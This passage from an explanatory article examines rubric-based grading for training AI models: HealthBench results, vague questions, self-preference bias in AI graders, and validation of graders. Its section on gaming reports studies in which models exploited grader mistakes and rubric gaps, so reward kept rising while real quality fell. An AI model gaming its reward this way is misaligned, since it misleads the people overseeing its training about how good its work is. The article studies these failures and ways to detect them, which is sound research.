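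| Explains how the drug can cause dizziness | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests measuring blood pressure at home | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending a new dose | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.70** | **0.58** | **1.00** |

Response A scores higher than response B, even though A omits the one sentence that could prevent serious harm and B includes it. Response C gets full marks because it meets every criterion, but it also contains the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure drug. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and no criterion covers this error.

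Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent the first problem with a rule much like Cognition's hard stops for code. If a response fails any essential criterion, its reward is zero. A would then get 0, and B would keep its 0.58. But if all 16 responses fail an essential criterion, they all get zero, and the algorithm can't learn which came closest. The rule also doesn't address C.

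Yu and colleagues, who work on questions about images, also let a program do as much of the grading as possible. For a criterion about a time or a number, the AI model only copies the value out of the response, without seeing the right answer, and a program compares that value with the right answer.

### Results in medicine

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 different criteria written by physicians, which GPT-4.1 uses to grade responses.

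*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) compares this grader with physicians using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages how well a grader identifies the criteria a response meets and those it doesn't. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 overall. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, and disagreed in about 22.5% of cases. The grader matches physicians about as well as they match one another.

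Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to test their method. Training with rubrics produced scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on plain scores from 1 to 10. To find out where the gain came from, they trained models on 3,500 of the HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the grader saw during training, besides the question and the response | HealthBench score |
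|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by an AI model that had no reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric by an AI model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

Either a reference answer or a rubric adds about 8 points on its own, and the two together add 12. AI-written rubrics worked as well as the physicians' when the model had a good answer to start from.

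However, GPT-4o-mini scored the responses in both training and the main test. If a model had learned to exploit this grader's mistakes, the test would have counted that as progress. Gunjal and colleagues also tested on multiple-choice science questions with known answers, which avoids this problem. The improvement there was at most 7%.

### Vague questions, vague rubrics

A rubric can't be much more specific than the question. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "explain machine learning", which has too many good answers for any list to cover. The rubric writer then falls back on vague criteria, which graders apply inconsistently.

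A rubric criterion can either contain the answer or assume the grader knows it. A grader can check whether a response says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding just by looking for the statement, but has to know the science to judge whether the response gives a "scientifically accurate explanation". Four AI graders agreed with a fifth AI grader more often on criteria that contain the answer (an average kappa of 0.72, against 0.61), though the sample included only 59 criteria that assume the grader knows it.

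Adding detail to a question can make its rubric less useful for training. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe for men. An AI model narrowed this to the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline, and the rubric then required a figure from that guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so their rewards were identical and the model being trained could learn nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues instead take key points from several stronger models' answers and build a realistic case around them. In this example, a sports doctor reviews a powerlifter's unusually high test result. The new rubric had 13 criteria, and the four responses differed on ten of them.

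Training on rewritten questions raised a model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 71.0 to 76.5, while training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, which were unlike the training questions, rose from 56.4 to 62.7 with the rewritten questions and to 58.1 with the originals. The score on the narrative test, which has known answers, rose by about 4 points. These three results come from single training runs.

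Rubrics can therefore help with tasks that no program can check. But part of QUBRIC's success comes from replacing vague questions with more precise ones. The gains on other tests suggest that some of the skill carries over, but people will still ask vague questions that no rubric covers well.

### Gaming the grader and gaming the rubric

A model that trains on rubric scores can exploit mistakes by the grader or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and had three leading models from different companies check the results against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and counted those that all three checkers rejected:

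| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, most of the medical model's apparent improvement late in training came from the grader crediting responses for criteria they did not meet. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward kept rising. The grader typically accepted half of a two-part criterion, credited a point that the response only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

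A better grader didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's responses scored higher for completeness (+1.07) but lower for accuracy (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) and especially conciseness (−2.91).

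One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what belongs in an answer than all the ways it could go wrong. HealthBench's physicians did better, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding errors or unwanted content. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their AI-written rubrics, the results didn't change, perhaps because the model wasn't making those mistakes. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which used one model to insert errors into another's answers to HealthBench questions, also describes made-up facts as a blind spot of medical rubrics.

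Mahmoud and colleagues used no human judges in the comparison with and without rubrics, and they trained each model only once. Without a rubric, the checkers preferred the original model, whose responses were much shorter. A general preference for short responses probably doesn't explain this, because Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *PRIMEAPE* that ten of twelve AI graders favoured longer responses more often than people did.

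Researchers have tried several ways to slow this down. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out random criteria at every step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without it. This likelihood stopped rising roughly when the checkers' scores peaked.

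*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds criteria to the rubric during training. When the researchers trained a model to write stories against a single criterion, such as plot coherence, overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model grades the stories by comparing them in pairs on each criterion. Three professional annotators, who judged 500 pairs each, preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. Because people judged the results, this is some of the best evidence that rubric training improves work that no program can score. However, only an AI grader compared the method with ordinary rubric training, and it favoured the new method 71.4% of the time.

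### Who checks the grader

Developers usually validate a grader by measuring how often it agrees with people. This is circular if they introduced the grader because people's judgements were unreliable. Suppose people are right about 80% of outputs and make the same predictable mistake on the other 20%. A perfect grader would agree with them 80% of the time. A grader that copies their verdicts, except for a random error one time in ten, would agree with them 90% of the time but be right only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A developer who chooses the grader with the higher agreement will therefore pick the less accurate one.

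Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The five-point gap doesn't show how often the grader was wrong, because the grader may have caught errors that the experts missed or shared their bias towards polished layouts. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The researchers link this to evidence that models favour their own responses. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, and they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

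People who check an AI grader can also be influenced by it. Zhang and colleagues had annotators review 100 verdicts, and the five AI graders agreed with them 75% to 86% of the time. But the annotators had seen the graders' verdicts and reasons first, which may have anchored them. The choice of grader also affects how lenient the reward is. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 responses and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13.

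Reading an AI grader's explanation is not enough to check its verdict either. Mikhailov and colleagues collected 11,025 human preferences, with written reasons, on pairs of AI responses in seven languages. AI graders often gave reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts.

### When the grader marks its own work

Researchers can avoid the circularity by testing graders on criteria that a program can also check. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) does this with simple instructions, such as using no commas, and with tests for code. Twelve models graded their own responses and one another's. The paper measures each grader's self-preference as the share of its own failures that it wrongly passed, divided by the same share for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

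On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but few significantly so. On code, most were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the code criteria, so its ratio is based on few errors. On HealthBench, where the majority verdict of five AI graders served as the reference, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, while a few models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own responses more harshly than others'. On the simple instructions, a majority vote of several graders reduced the bias but did not remove it.

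A model may accept its own mistakes because it favours its own writing or because it can't recognise them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations for graders that choose between two answers. They measured how often a grader chose its own answer when that answer was the worse one. Then they replaced it with another model's bad answer to the same question. If the grader chose that one just as often, the question was too hard for it to judge, and it wasn't favouring its own writing.

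On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. (The paper's abstract words the 89.6% differently, but the results for individual models fit the introduction's wording, which is used here.) Some bias remained. On one set of general requests, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more often than it chose other models' bad answers.

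The two studies don't contradict each other. Roytburg and colleagues tested choices between answers, not rubrics, and Pombal and colleagues say their own result holds after accounting for task difficulty and grader quality. Still, GPT-5's high ratio on code may partly have the same cause, since the bugs that remain in its programs are presumably the hardest for it to detect.

Under both explanations, a grader closely related to the model being trained will tend to pass the errors that the model tends to make. But the explanations call for different remedies. Disguising the source of a response could reduce favouritism, but only a stronger or sufficiently different grader can find errors that the first one can't detect.

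### What written criteria change

Rubrics clearly save labour, but the evidence that they make grading more consistent is weaker. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with graders of different sizes, rubrics raised the HealthBench scores but barely narrowed their range, which was 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 without.

The greatest advantage of written rubrics is probably that people can read them. A physician who looks at the four criteria for the dizzy patient may notice that none mentions other medicines, and can add a criterion for them before training starts. Nobody could find that gap by looking inside a reward model trained on thousands of choices.

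Writing criteria down can also turn random errors into systematic ones. If 100 physicians each judge some responses, one physician's odd belief about ibuprofen affects only a few labels, and the others outvote it. If that physician writes the rubric, the grader applies the belief to every response. On hard-to-supervise tasks, most experts may share the misconception, in which case reviewing the rubric won't reveal it.

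Developers can detect some criteria missing from a rubric by having a few people judge whole responses without seeing it. If these people start to prefer an earlier version of the model while the rubric scores of newer versions are still rising, the rubric probably omits something they care about.
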